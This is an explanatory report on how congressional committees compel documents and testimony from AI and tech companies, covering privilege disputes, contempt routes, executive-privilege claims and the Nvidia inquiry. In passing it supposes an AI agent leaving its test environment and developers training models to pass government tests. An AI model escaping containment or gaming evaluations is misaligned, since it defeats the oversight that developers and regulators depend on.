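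Witnesses have also escaped punishment because a committee broke its own rules. The Congressional Research Service describes two such cases from the 1960s. In *Yellin v. United States*, the committee had not properly considered a request for a private hearing. In *Gojack v. United States*, the committee had never formally approved the investigation. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to check whether a committee has followed its rules before they raise constitutional objections.

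### Lawyers' advice and the Navarro ruling

The most disputed ground for refusal is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", the material lawyers prepare for litigation. Both could matter after an AI incident, because companies often hire outside lawyers to run the internal investigation and may claim that their analysis is privileged. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a firm cannot refuse to say when an AI agent left its test environment just because it told its lawyers.

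These protections are common-law privileges, meaning that judges created them. Congress maintains that they cannot limit an investigative power that comes from the Constitution. In 1857 the House rejected a proposal to require it to recognise attorney-client privilege, according to King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026). The rules of the House science and natural resources committees leave such claims to the chair's discretion, subject to an appeal to the full committee. In July 2026 the science committee's leaders told the president of the National Academies of Sciences that common-law privileges do not automatically limit what Congress can see.

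Committees rarely press their demands for privileged material as far as they could. King & Spalding, a law firm that advises companies facing these inquiries, reports that committees routinely honour the privilege or accept a briefing or other documents instead. If a company volunteers a privileged memo to Congress, it may lose the right to withhold it from regulators or from people who are suing it, so its lawyers will want a written record that the committee compelled the disclosure.

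In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a jury's conviction of Peter Navarro, a former Trump aide, for contempt. He had ignored a subpoena from the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Companies can now quote Judge Millett's statement in *United States v. Navarro* (2026), made in a description of the general law, that people who receive congressional subpoenas "retain common law and constitutional privileges". She was quoting the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Trump v. Mazars*.

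The D.C. Circuit did not need that sentence to decide the case, because Navarro had relied on executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain communications confidential, and not on attorney-client privilege. He lost because neither Trump nor anyone authorised by him had invoked executive privilege against this subpoena. The court gave a second, independent reason: Navarro had also withheld material about his own book and public statements, which executive privilege could not have covered.

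Lawyers call such a remark dictum, and later courts need not follow it. Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026) tells clients that the court "reaffirmed" that common-law privileges apply, which makes the ruling sound more settled than it is. King & Spalding more carefully describes the sentence as dictum, but says it will still carry weight because the same court would probably hear the next dispute.

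The statement in *Mazars* was also dictum. That case concerned a sitting president's financial records, and the Supreme Court sent it back because the lower courts had not given enough weight to the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned attorney-client communications while describing the general limits on subpoenas. He cited an account of the Senate's Whitewater inquiry in the 1990s, in which the Clintons handed over notes of a meeting with their lawyers after the committee agreed that this would not waive the privilege. That agreement does not establish that they could have refused. In *Bragg v. Jordan* (2023), a federal judge in New York read Roberts's words to mean only that a witness may raise the privilege and the committee may then overrule it.

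No federal appeals court has settled the question, and the rest of the *Navarro* ruling makes it risky to test. Millett confirmed that a witness who deliberately defies a subpoena can be guilty of contempt even if he honestly believed the law allowed him to. An executive who relied on her remark about privileges to withhold a legal memo could go to prison if a later court disagreed with her.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality contracts

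Companies also object that an answer would reveal trade secrets, such as how an AI firm trains its models. Congress does not treat this as a reason to withhold evidence, and courts have generally presumed that committees will handle such information responsibly. The D.C. Circuit relied on that presumption in *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), when it refused the company's request to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee confidential estimates of the company's natural gas reserves.

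The firm and the committee usually argue about how the committee will see the secret. Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* lists private review by the committee among the usual compromises. Staff could inspect an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at the company's office without taking a copy that someone might steal. They would probably learn more from test results and internal messages than from the weights.

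Confidentiality contracts are an even weaker ground for refusing, because private parties cannot cancel a legal duty to testify by agreement. House committees' standard subpoena instructions reject non-disclosure agreements as a reason to withhold documents. A contract can still discourage someone from answering a letter without a subpoena, since a voluntary disclosure might breach it. Witnesses who want to cooperate sometimes ask for a "friendly subpoena" so they can say the law required them to speak. An outside researcher who has tested an AI model under a contract with its developer might want one for the same reason.

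### Whether a committee can publish what it gets

Once a committee has a company's documents, the courts will almost never stop it from publishing them. Carl Ferrer, Backpage's chief executive, asked the D.C. Circuit to make a Senate subcommittee return or destroy documents he had handed over, or at least stop publishing them. Judge David Tatel's opinion in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* (2017) held that the court had no power to order any of this. Tatel said the court might have granted the request if a federal agency had held the papers, but the separation of powers, including the Speech or Debate Clause, protects a committee's use of material in its legislative work.

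This protection extends to stolen documents. In the 1990s a paralegal at a law firm working for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson took internal papers, which reached a House subcommittee. The law firm sued him for breach of contract and demanded the subcommittee's copies from two congressmen. The D.C. Circuit refused to enforce the demand.

The Speech or Debate Clause has some limits. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that it did not cover a senator's alleged private arrangement with a publisher to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Tatel also left open whether a court could block the release of material that has nothing to do with legislation. An AI firm's security records would rarely be that unrelated if the committee was studying AI security.

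To keep material confidential, companies therefore depend on Congress's own rules and any terms they can negotiate. The Congressional Research Service notes that confidential material received in a closed session can be released only by majority vote, but the people voting are those most likely to want it public. Morrison Foerster advises clients to assume that anything they produce to Congress will become public.

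### The three enforcement routes

When negotiation fails, Congress can detain the witness on its own authority, ask the Justice Department to prosecute, or seek a court order requiring compliance. Seeking a court order works differently in the House and the Senate.

| Route | Who has to act | What the witness faces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent contempt | The House or Senate alone | Arrest and detention by the chamber | Neither chamber has detained anyone this way since the 1930s |
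| Criminal contempt | The chamber, then a federal prosecutor, a grand jury and a trial court | A fine and up to a year in prison | The Justice Department may decline to prosecute |
| Civil suit by the Senate | The full Senate, then a federal judge | A court order, with fines or jail for disobeying it | Appeals cause delay, and the statute excludes many disputes with federal officials |
| Civil suit by the House | The House, then a federal judge | The same, if the court accepts the case | No statute expressly authorises the suit |

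Inherent contempt is the power the Senate used in the 1920s to arrest Mally Daugherty. The chamber votes to bring in the witness, its sergeant-at-arms makes the arrest, and the members hold a trial on the floor. They can detain the witness as punishment or until he complies. The Senate last used the power against William MacCracken, a lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers from his files during a committee's inquiry into airmail contracts. The Supreme Court upheld the Senate's authority in 1935, and MacCracken spent ten days in jail.

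This route needs no help from the president or a prosecutor and could in principle take only days. But Congress would have to hold a trial and find somewhere to keep the prisoner, who could immediately ask a court for release. The Congressional Research Service says in *Congress’s Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* that the power survives, subject to practical limits, and elsewhere calls it "long-dormant". Arresting the head of a major company might also win more sympathy for the company than for Congress.

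Contempt of Congress has been a statutory crime since 1857. Under the current law (2 U.S.C. §§ 192 and 194), a committee reports the refusal to its chamber. If the chamber approves a contempt citation, its presiding officer sends the case to the local US attorney, a federal prosecutor "whose duty it shall be" to put it before a grand jury. But the Justice Department has long claimed that it can choose whether to proceed.

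Navarro's case shows how slow a contempt prosecution can be even when the prosecutor is willing. He missed the committee's deadlines in February and March 2022. The House held him in contempt in April, a grand jury indicted him in June, and a jury convicted him in September 2023. The committee had dissolved eight months before the conviction. A conviction also punishes the witness without making him hand anything over, so the threat of prosecution is more useful to investigators than the prosecution itself.

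The Justice Department can leave a contempt case alone. Nearly two years after the Senate voted unanimously against de la Torre, Millett still described a contempt prosecution as a possibility. The department can also drop a case after winning it. Steve Bannon, another Trump ally, was convicted in 2022 of defying the January 6 committee and served his sentence in 2024. In February 2026 Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, asked to dismiss the charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Clears Path for DOJ to Erase Bannon Conviction*. In April the Supreme Court vacated the judgment against him so that the lower courts could consider the request, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bannon v. United States* (2026).

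The purpose of a civil suit is to get the evidence. Section 1365 of title 28, which Congress passed in 1978, lets the Senate ask the federal district court in Washington to enforce a subpoena. The full Senate has to adopt a resolution before its lawyers can file. The judge then hears the witness's objections and can order him to comply. If he still refuses, the court can fine or jail him until he does. The law exempts federal officials who assert a governmental privilege while acting in their official capacity, but not private executives.

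Section 1365 covers subpoenas to "any natural person", which means a human being. A Senate committee that expects an AI firm to resist therefore has good reason to address the subpoena to the chief executive or another official who controls the records, as well as to the company.

The House has no equivalent law. It has voted to authorise suits and relied on the federal courts' general power to decide questions of federal law. In August 2020 a D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the House had no right to bring such a suit against Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer. The full court set that ruling aside, and the parties settled before the court decided the question. A company that the House sued could raise the argument again, which would add delay even if the company lost.

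### Backpage, 2015–2017

The Senate used section 1365 against a technology executive in the Backpage case. In April 2015 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which was examining online sex trafficking, asked Backpage how it screened its "adult" advertisements. The company sent its top lawyer for an interview. The subcommittee found some of her answers inadequate and sent further questions, which Backpage ignored.

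On 7 July the subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage. The company objected that the demand was too broad and violated the First Amendment, and it maintained the First Amendment objection even after the subcommittee offered to narrow the request. On 1 October the subcommittee withdrew that subpoena and sent a new one to Ferrer personally, asking for eight categories of documents. He produced a handful of documents and refused to search for more. In November he sent several others and said for the first time that he was also withholding some as privileged.

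The senators then needed the full Senate to authorise a suit, which it did unanimously in March 2016. They applied to the district court on 29 March (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2016). Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for them on 5 August and gave Ferrer ten days to comply. He asked three courts in turn to suspend the order. He produced about 110,000 pages on 13 September, the day the Supreme Court refused his request. This was fourteen months after the first subpoena and five and a half months after the Senate went to court.

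Ferrer also told Collyer, for the first time in her court, that some of the remaining documents were covered by attorney-client privilege. She ruled that he had raised this too late. The D.C. Circuit let him withhold those documents during his appeal, and the subcommittee never received them.

In January 2017 the Senate subcommittee published a report concluding, partly from Backpage's own records, that the company had edited advertisements to delete words suggesting the sale of children, then run them. Ferrer and other executives invoked the Fifth Amendment at a hearing that month, but the subcommittee already had the documents it needed.

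In May the D.C. Circuit dismissed Ferrer's appeal because the investigation was over and nothing remained for the judges to order. It also vacated Collyer's rulings. Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege, Congressional Investigations* (2017) pointed out that this left the law on attorney-client privilege as uncertain as before. Tatel explained that a future witness who wanted an answer would have to withhold the documents despite the court's order, accept a finding of contempt and appeal against that finding.

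Few companies would go that far. When Collyer ruled in 2016, Inside Political Law wrote that most private firms could not endure the publicity of a contempt proceeding. An AI firm that sells to banks and government departments has more to lose from a contempt vote than Backpage, which was defending the business that had made it notorious. The AI firm therefore has more reason to settle.

### If the Justice Department does nothing

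A criminal case cannot get past the US attorney's office unless a federal prosecutor is willing to bring it. The Senate's civil suit can still go ahead, because the Senate's own lawyers bring it and a judge decides it. That makes it the most dependable way to force documents out of a private executive the administration wants to protect. However, even a committee chair who can issue subpoenas without a vote needs the full Senate to authorise the suit.

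The House can try a civil suit without a statute authorizing it, or revive its inherent contempt power. Either would invite a legal fight over the House's powers before anyone reached the evidence. With Democrats controlling both chambers from January 2027, it might be simpler for a Senate committee to subpoena the same records.

Time would still be a problem. If a Senate committee subpoenaed an AI executive in February 2027 and the dispute moved at the pace of the Backpage case, the committee would get most of the documents in April 2028. It would then have about nine months to read them, hold hearings and write a law before the Congress ended.

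## When the executive branch objects or holds the evidence

The Backpage dispute was between a Senate subcommittee and a company. An administration that wants to protect a firm, or itself, can make a committee's job harder. It can claim executive privilege over the firm's communications with the White House, classify evidence, keep its officials from testifying, or review the firm's products without publishing the results.

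Democrats expected the White House to resist them after the midterms, so they planned to subpoena companies, colleges and private citizens instead, according to Axios' *DOJ seeks to shield Trump advisers from Dem probes* (2026). In August 2026 the Justice Department published a legal opinion that could hinder that plan.

### The opinion on private advisers

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026) that the president can withhold some communications with people outside government. The opinion answered a general question from the White House counsel. To qualify, a communication must relate to official presidential decisions, involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers, and be confidential. A "private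 adviser" can be anyone the president consults outside the executive branch, so the term could cover the head of an AI company.

The office starts from *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for presidential communications because people tend to hold back when they expect their words to become public. It argues that this concern is even stronger for outsiders, because officials have sworn an oath and are already publicly associated with the president, while someone with a business to protect may prefer to say nothing. The office adds that presidents have always taken outside advice. Andrew Jackson had his "Kitchen Cabinet" of friends and associates, and Grover Cleveland called in the banker J.P. Morgan in 1895 when the Treasury was short of gold.

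The office relies heavily on *In re Sealed Case* (1997), which held that the privilege covers communications the president's advisers "solicited and received from others". The office takes "others" to include people outside government. It also cites a 1976 ruling that the government kept an interest in the confidentiality of material held by a telephone company. On this reasoning, a firm's own copy of a message to the president could be privileged.

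The Justice Department had made a similar claim in 2007 about the George W. Bush White House's contacts with outsiders over the dismissal of federal prosecutors. The law firm Sidley sees the 2026 opinion as a shift because it turns conclusions about particular situations into a general rule.

### Which messages it would cover

The opinion does not cover the president's personal business or anything he has already made public. Just Security's *What OLC’s Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (2026) argues that the opinion probably excludes most lobbying too, since a company asking for a licence or contract is seeking a benefit for itself. Messages to agency staff would usually fall outside it as well. The Office of Legal Counsel did not decide how far the privilege covers contacts between companies and White House officials that don't involve the president,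 which is how many firms deal with the White House.

The line could be hard to draw for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had a seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. If President Trump privately asked for his views on AI policy, Huang's answer might meet all three conditions. But Huang could use the same conversation to ask Trump to let Nvidia sell a particular chip to China, and that request would look more like lobbying.

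A company cannot claim executive privilege for itself. As in Peter Navarro's case, the president must invoke it or authorise someone else to do so, and a firm that withholds messages because it assumes they are privileged risks a contempt conviction.

The D.C. Circuit held in 1974 that Congress can overcome even a valid claim of executive privilege by showing that the information is "demonstrably critical" to its work. If the Senate sued a private company's executive for the documents, a judge could weigh the Senate's need for them against the executive branch's interest in confidentiality.

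The opinion may therefore delay more evidence than it blocks. A company that receives a request can now say that it needs to consult the White House first. Just Security warns that committee staff may treat a long consultation as obstruction and move to a subpoena. In Legal 500, Wiley also warns that companies could face a subpoena for information the White House wants kept confidential. Nvidia and OpenAI were among five technology companies that did not respond when Semafor sought their views for *Tech companies mum on Trump executive privilege memo* (2026).

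### Objections to the opinion

The strongest criticism is that the office presents an open question as settled. The office writes that courts have recognised the privilege for private advisers, but Executive Functions' *OLC's Strange Opinion on Private Advisers* finds no decision that does so. The judges in *In re Sealed Case* did not consider private parties and warned that courts should read the privilege narrowly. A 1993 case the office also cites was about whether an open-meetings law applied to a task force of government officials chaired by the First Lady, and did not decide whether anyone could withhold documents from a subpoena.

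Executive Functions also objects that the White House asked about no particular adviser or subject, so the opinion offers little guidance on any real dispute. It expects Congress to ignore the opinion. Republican-led Houses held attorneys general of the Obama and Biden administrations in contempt even though Justice Department opinions supported their refusals to comply. Senator Adam Schiff and several colleagues had already objected to the new opinion in a letter to the White House counsel, calling its claims a serious concern for oversight (Schiff 2026).

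Commentators disagree about how much weight judges will give the opinion. Just Security says courts generally defer to the office's opinions, though they are not bound by them. Executive Functions argues that judges have nothing to defer to here, because they give weight to long-standing executive practice and no such practice exists for private advisers. That argument seems better, because the history in the opinion shows only that presidents often consulted outsiders, which nobody disputes. It does not show that Congress accepted a right to keep those conversations secret.

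The first ruling on this privilege may come from the American Bar Association's lawsuit against the administration over its treatment of large law firms, which doesn't involve Congress. The association subpoenaed Boris Epshteyn, a personal lawyer and adviser to Trump, and the Justice Department asked the court to cancel the subpoenas, partly because of the privilege. According to Executive Functions, the Supreme Court may end up deciding the question in an emergency order.

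### Classified tests and an unpublished framework

When the government itself examines an AI model, lawmakers may not know which tests it ran or what rules it followed. That can make this evidence harder to request than a message that a committee knows exists.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary federal review of advanced AI models. Developers work with the government to decide whether a model under development is covered, and officials may get access to it up to 30 days before release. A separate framework covers details such as how officials protect a company's intellectual property. The White House went through the framework with selected companies in August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The order also makes the process for testing models' cyber capabilities classified.

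The White House declined to explain its decision to Axios, but one can make a case for secrecy. Publishing detailed cyber tests could show attackers which abilities worry the government, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. Companies might also refuse to share an unreleased model if competitors could learn about it, and the scheme is voluntary, so the government depends on their cooperation.

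*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations wrote to the White House in September asking it to release the framework. They included the conservative-leaning R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that the government owes the public an account of how it reviews powerful models, and that secrecy favours the largest developers because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. They also wanted Congress involved. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records.

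The case for secrecy is much stronger for the tests than for the rules. The White House could publish which models qualify, how long officials have to examine them and what happens after a bad result, without releasing any test questions. It could also show the full framework to a committee in private.

Without the rules, a committee investigating a model after an accident can't easily tell whether the government reviewed it beforehand. If officials had warned the developer, lawmakers would want to know why the model was released anyway. If officials had found nothing, lawmakers would question the quality of the tests. The developer may know the answer, but its employees could be prosecuted for disclosing classified results without permission. Classification can stop a willing witness from answering in a way that an ordinary confidentiality contract can't.

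### Company papers in an agency's files

A government agency can also help a committee, because it may already have collected the records the committee wants. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are binding orders to provide documents, written answers or testimony. The agency can ask a federal court to enforce them. The FTC was investigating possible consumer-protection violations and wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency planned to send demands to other organisations later.

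Section 21 of the Federal Trade Commission Act restricts whom the agency may show such material, with an exception for either chamber of Congress and any committee or subcommittee. If Congress requests information that the company has marked confidential, the FTC must notify the company immediately. The company can then try to negotiate, but Ashland Oil's failure to block a similar disclosure in the 1970s suggests that the courts would give the company little help. The exception does not mention individual members, so a group of lawmakers writing without a committee could not rely on it.

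Getting records from an agency that already holds them can save a committee months, because the agency's lawyers have already worked out which records matter and argued with the company over what is missing. But the FTC asks questions that fit consumer-protection law, so it may have little reason to request records about a model that no customer has used.

The FTC might also resist sharing files from an open investigation. The Office of Legal Counsel says executive privilege can protect law-enforcement information. A committee could then ask OpenAI and Anthropic for copies of everything they gave the FTC. The companies would have trouble arguing that their own incident logs were covered by executive privilege because an agency held copies.

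The FTC's lawyers question any executive who testifies under one of these demands. A committee that wants to question the same executive has to send its own invitation or subpoena.

Other agencies also hold evidence about technology companies. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of the Commerce Department's approval for Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell more than 850,000 chips to Chinese companies. In *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026), the Associated Press called the release a rare step and reported that the Pentagon had linked some of the buyers to China's military. The release gave lawmakers a record to compare with what Nvidia's executives told them.

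### The Nvidia inquiry

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of them ended up in China illegally. US officials accuse a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). Beijing denies the accusation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

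Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation as chief executive on 11 November. The next day, the Republican chairs of the House Foreign Affairs, Intelligence and China committees sent letters giving him and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, until 8 p.m. on 13 November to agree to closed-door interviews or face subpoenas. IANS (2026) pointed out that the letters set out subjects for questioning and did not establish wrongdoing by Nvidia or its executives.

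Trump and Vice-President JD Vance then personally urged the board to take Huang back, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang said ‘I do not recall’ 138 times*. The board reinstated him on 23 November and acknowledged receiving "input from senior levels of the United States government". The administration was now part of the events the committees were investigating, and senators from both parties asked which officials had spoken to the board and what they had said. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects their statements.

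Both men appeared without a subpoena. The leaders of two committees questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. By the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. He told them that Nvidia's $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom was unrelated to the administration's decision a month later to let the company sell its H200 chips to China, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

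The chairs released the transcript three days later (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026)), which let outsiders check what lawmakers had said about the session. According to an early account, Huang admitted deleting messages with Trump, but in the transcript he could not recall whether he had. He also agreed that people were smuggling chips, but said Nvidia had followed the law (ABP Live's *‘I Made 1st Move On Alice’*).

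Teter's interview the following day lasted nine and a half hours. Asking the two executives the same questions separately exposed differences that a single interview might have missed. Huang had described Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, but according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, Teter said it wasn't really him. Huang had taken his own phone and laptop to China, while Teter said he used loaned devices there.

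The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Teter was asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang, and replied that one "must consider the possibility". His answer is a suspicion about a colleague's motives, and the committee's Republican majority chose which answers to highlight. Of the two chairs in the room, Brian Mast said Teter "knew all the answers", while John Moolenaar complained that Teter had been unclear about export compliance.

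Members of the House Intelligence Committee receive regular intelligence briefings, so they were among the people best placed to ask about smuggling, but they were absent from the interviews. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that its chair had left it out. The committee invited Huang to a classified session the following week. Dividing the work this way protects secrets, but the lawmakers questioning a witness may not know which of his answers the intelligence contradicts.

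The Senate Banking Committee had to press harder to get the administration's own witness. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approves chip exports, withdrew from a committee hearing. On 1 December the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to testify. About an hour later a White House official said Lutnick would testify (Hindustan Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify before Congress on Nvidia*). The White House denied having told him to stay away, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*.

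The committee still authorised a subpoena on 3 December in case Lutnick failed to appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). He was also due to give a transcribed interview on 17 December, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening inquiry*. The threat probably worked because it came from the president's own party. Scott had the votes to carry it out, and the White House could not easily dismiss him as a partisan opponent.

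Huang testified publicly before the same Senate committee on 3 December and acknowledged that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China. The company announced new security measures, and the House chairs called for export-control legislation before the end of the year. Nvidia also told investors that its quarterly report would be late because of an independent investigation into Huang's relationship and possible violations of company policy and US law. The Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*), which is not an accusation.

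On 4 December, Trump said he hoped Congress could "get everything out" and that Huang could then return to work. ABP Live reported this as a call for the hearings to end, but his quoted words were milder.

Four senior House Democrats had written to Trump on 24 November to ask what he knew about Huang's relationship and when he learned of it. They also requested the White House's communications with Nvidia's board between 12 and 23 November and asked for a reply by 8 December. If he refuses, they can subpoena Nvidia for its copies once they chair their committees in January. Trump could then invoke the August opinion, perhaps by arguing that Huang's future was a matter of national security. But the decision to reinstate Huang was the board's to make, and messages urging a company to rehire its chief executive do not look much like confidential advice to a president.

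## Congressional missions that tested the executive's account

Lawmakers who doubt the executive branch's account can sometimes use a fact-finding mission, in which legislators, their staff or outside experts visit a site to gather evidence. These visitors don't have to wait for a department to open its files, but they usually need someone's permission to enter, and that person may also decide what they see.

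In 1943 senators investigated an aircraft-engine factory that the Army was defending against criticism. In the 1980s members of the House, and scientists working with a private environmental group, visited secret Soviet sites whose purpose Washington and Moscow disagreed about. Enough evidence has since come out to check much of what these visitors concluded.

### The Lockland engine plant, 1943

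Harry Truman, a little-known senator from Missouri, proposed an investigation of defence contracts in February 1941. The Senate unanimously created a special committee under him on 1 March, with seven members and $15,000, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. The committee could examine both the military and its suppliers. Truman asked the public to report irregularities, and thousands wrote in.

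In January 1943 the committee received complaints from Army inspectors at a factory in Lockland, Ohio, near Cincinnati, where Wright Aeronautical made engines for Army bombers and Navy aircraft. Wright's parent, Curtiss-Wright, was the country's second-largest war contractor. The Army had given the factory an "A" rating, which made the company mainly responsible for inspecting its own products while a small Army staff did spot checks. The Army therefore depended on Wright for much of what it knew about the engines. The Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945), the Army Air Forces' own account, notes that the company's capable head of inspection had left shortly after Wright earned the rating.

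The committee's staff looked into the complaints and found substance in them. The Army asked to investigate the matter itself, and Brigadier General Bennett Meyers announced that he could find nothing wrong, according to HistoryNet. A Senate subcommittee then held hearings in Cincinnati, where sixteen Army, government and company witnesses testified. One inspector recalled protesting about rough bearings and being told that in wartime "we couldn't be too choosey". An Army official described three engines on the loading dock that were marked ready to ship. When workers took them apart, they found that the engines were unfit for any aircraft.

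The witnesses also explained why the Army's spot checks had missed so much. Wright would not let Army inspectors use its precision instruments, saying the inspectors lacked the training. They could only examine parts by eye. If an inspector rejected a part and the company appealed, his superiors sided with the company. In its published findings, the committee accused Wright of falsifying tests, destroying records and forging inspection reports. More than a quarter of the engines had failed in at least one major part during a three-hour test run, according to TIME's *Truman v. a Giant* (1943).

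The Army's private response differed from its public one. After the testimony, Robert Lovett, the assistant secretary of war for air, asked Senator Homer Ferguson for authority to take corrective steps. An Army board reached the plant on 9 April. Some of its members questioned staff and checked whether the Senate's witnesses had told the truth, while others examined the engineering. Within two days the board had criticised both Wright's managers and the Air Forces' own supervision, and on 17 April it reported "unsafe material" in finished engines. The Army cut the plant's rating to B on 22 April. When inspectors rechecked the stock of spare parts, nearly every check found about 30% of the parts outside blueprint tolerances.

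When the Truman Committee published its report in July, the War Department played it down. Lieutenant General William Knudsen, a former General Motors executive who had led an Army investigation, acknowledged careless inspection but said he had not substantiated the belief that many defective engines had been shipped. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson denied that any engine "known to be defective" had gone into service. His denial could have been true even if faulty engines had left the factory, because an inspector who is allowed only to look at a gear can't tell whether the metal is hard enough.

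The committee replied that by the time Knudsen inspected the plant, Wright had learned of the worst failings and knew what he was looking for.

### What later evidence showed about Lockland

A court-martial in Cincinnati gave the Army's critics their best support. The Cincinnati Enquirer (1944) reported that company technicians admitted there in April 1944 to falsifying laboratory tests on a supervisor's orders. Witnesses also said that Army inspectors had passed parts they believed were defective. The court found three officers guilty of neglect of duty and ordered their dismissal from the service, subject to review.

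The same court acquitted the officers of two of the more serious accusations, conspiring to subvert government inspection and making false statements to the committee. One of them was Lieutenant Colonel Frank Greulich, the Air Forces' chief inspector, whom the senators had publicly accused of intimidating witnesses and making misstatements under oath. The committee had stronger support for its findings about the inspections than for its claims about the inspectors' motives.

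It is also hard to show that the engines harmed anyone. The Army traced the service histories of engines that Wright had built at Lockland between 18 January and 18 April 1943 and found that they had flown an average of 669 hours. A separate group of 100 engines, built just before 18 April, had run for an average of more than 775 hours. The Army concluded that both groups had performed satisfactorily. These figures suggest that most of the engines worked, but some could still have failed early. If ten of the 100 engines had failed after 25 hours and the other ninety had run for 860, the average would still have been about 776.

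Truman later said he had no doubt that the engines had killed young men in training planes. HistoryNet points out that this type of engine never powered a trainer, and that nobody could trace a particular crash to a Lockland engine. Truman also remembered going to the plant with a couple of senators, condemning 400 or 500 engines and sending two generals to the military prison at Leavenworth, but none of the three convicted officers was a general.

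Arthur Nutt, a senior Wright engineer, thought the whole affair was political. *Lockland Investigation* (Sithomas, 2023), a post on an engine-history forum, reproduces his handwritten comment that the report was designed to help Truman become vice-president. Nutt believed the trouble had started with a disgruntled inspector who had rejected a gear over a spilled drop of acid and been overruled by the chief Army inspector. The inspector may well have had a grudge, but a quarrel over one gear cannot explain why technicians falsified tests, or why the Army's own board found unsafe material in finished engines.

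Stricter inspection reduced engine production considerably. Lockland completed 829 engines in May 1943, when the schedule called for 1,700. TIME later reported that output had fallen 85% from its March peak. The Navy's aeronautics chief agreed that the irregularities needed correcting but thought the lost output was out of proportion to them, since the engines were serving well in the Pacific. Wright blamed the new inspections. The Army answered that its standards had not changed, and one inspector told the company to stop "stalling". When Senators Kilgore and Ferguson later came to testify at the court-martial, they said production was "way up", according to The Cincinnati Post's *Engine Production at Wright ‘Way Up’*.

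### The radar at Krasnoyarsk, 1987

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Large radars were the slowest part of such a defence to build, so the treaty restricted where each country could put them. A new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of the country's territory and face outward.

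The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and to face outward. The radar the Soviet Union was building near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to a Pentagon publication cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site*. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called it a clear violation and suspected it would help direct a nationwide missile defence. In May 1987 the House voted 416–0 that building it broke the treaty.

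Three Democratic members of the House, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visited the radar on 5 September 1987. They had no legal power to enter a Soviet site and went at the invitation of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and senior officials. The trip grew out of contacts between Soviet scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that also worked on arms control. Four congressional staff members, including an electronics expert from the House Armed Services Committee, went with them, as did a seismologist and the NRDC's chief scientist, the nuclear physicist Thomas Cochran.

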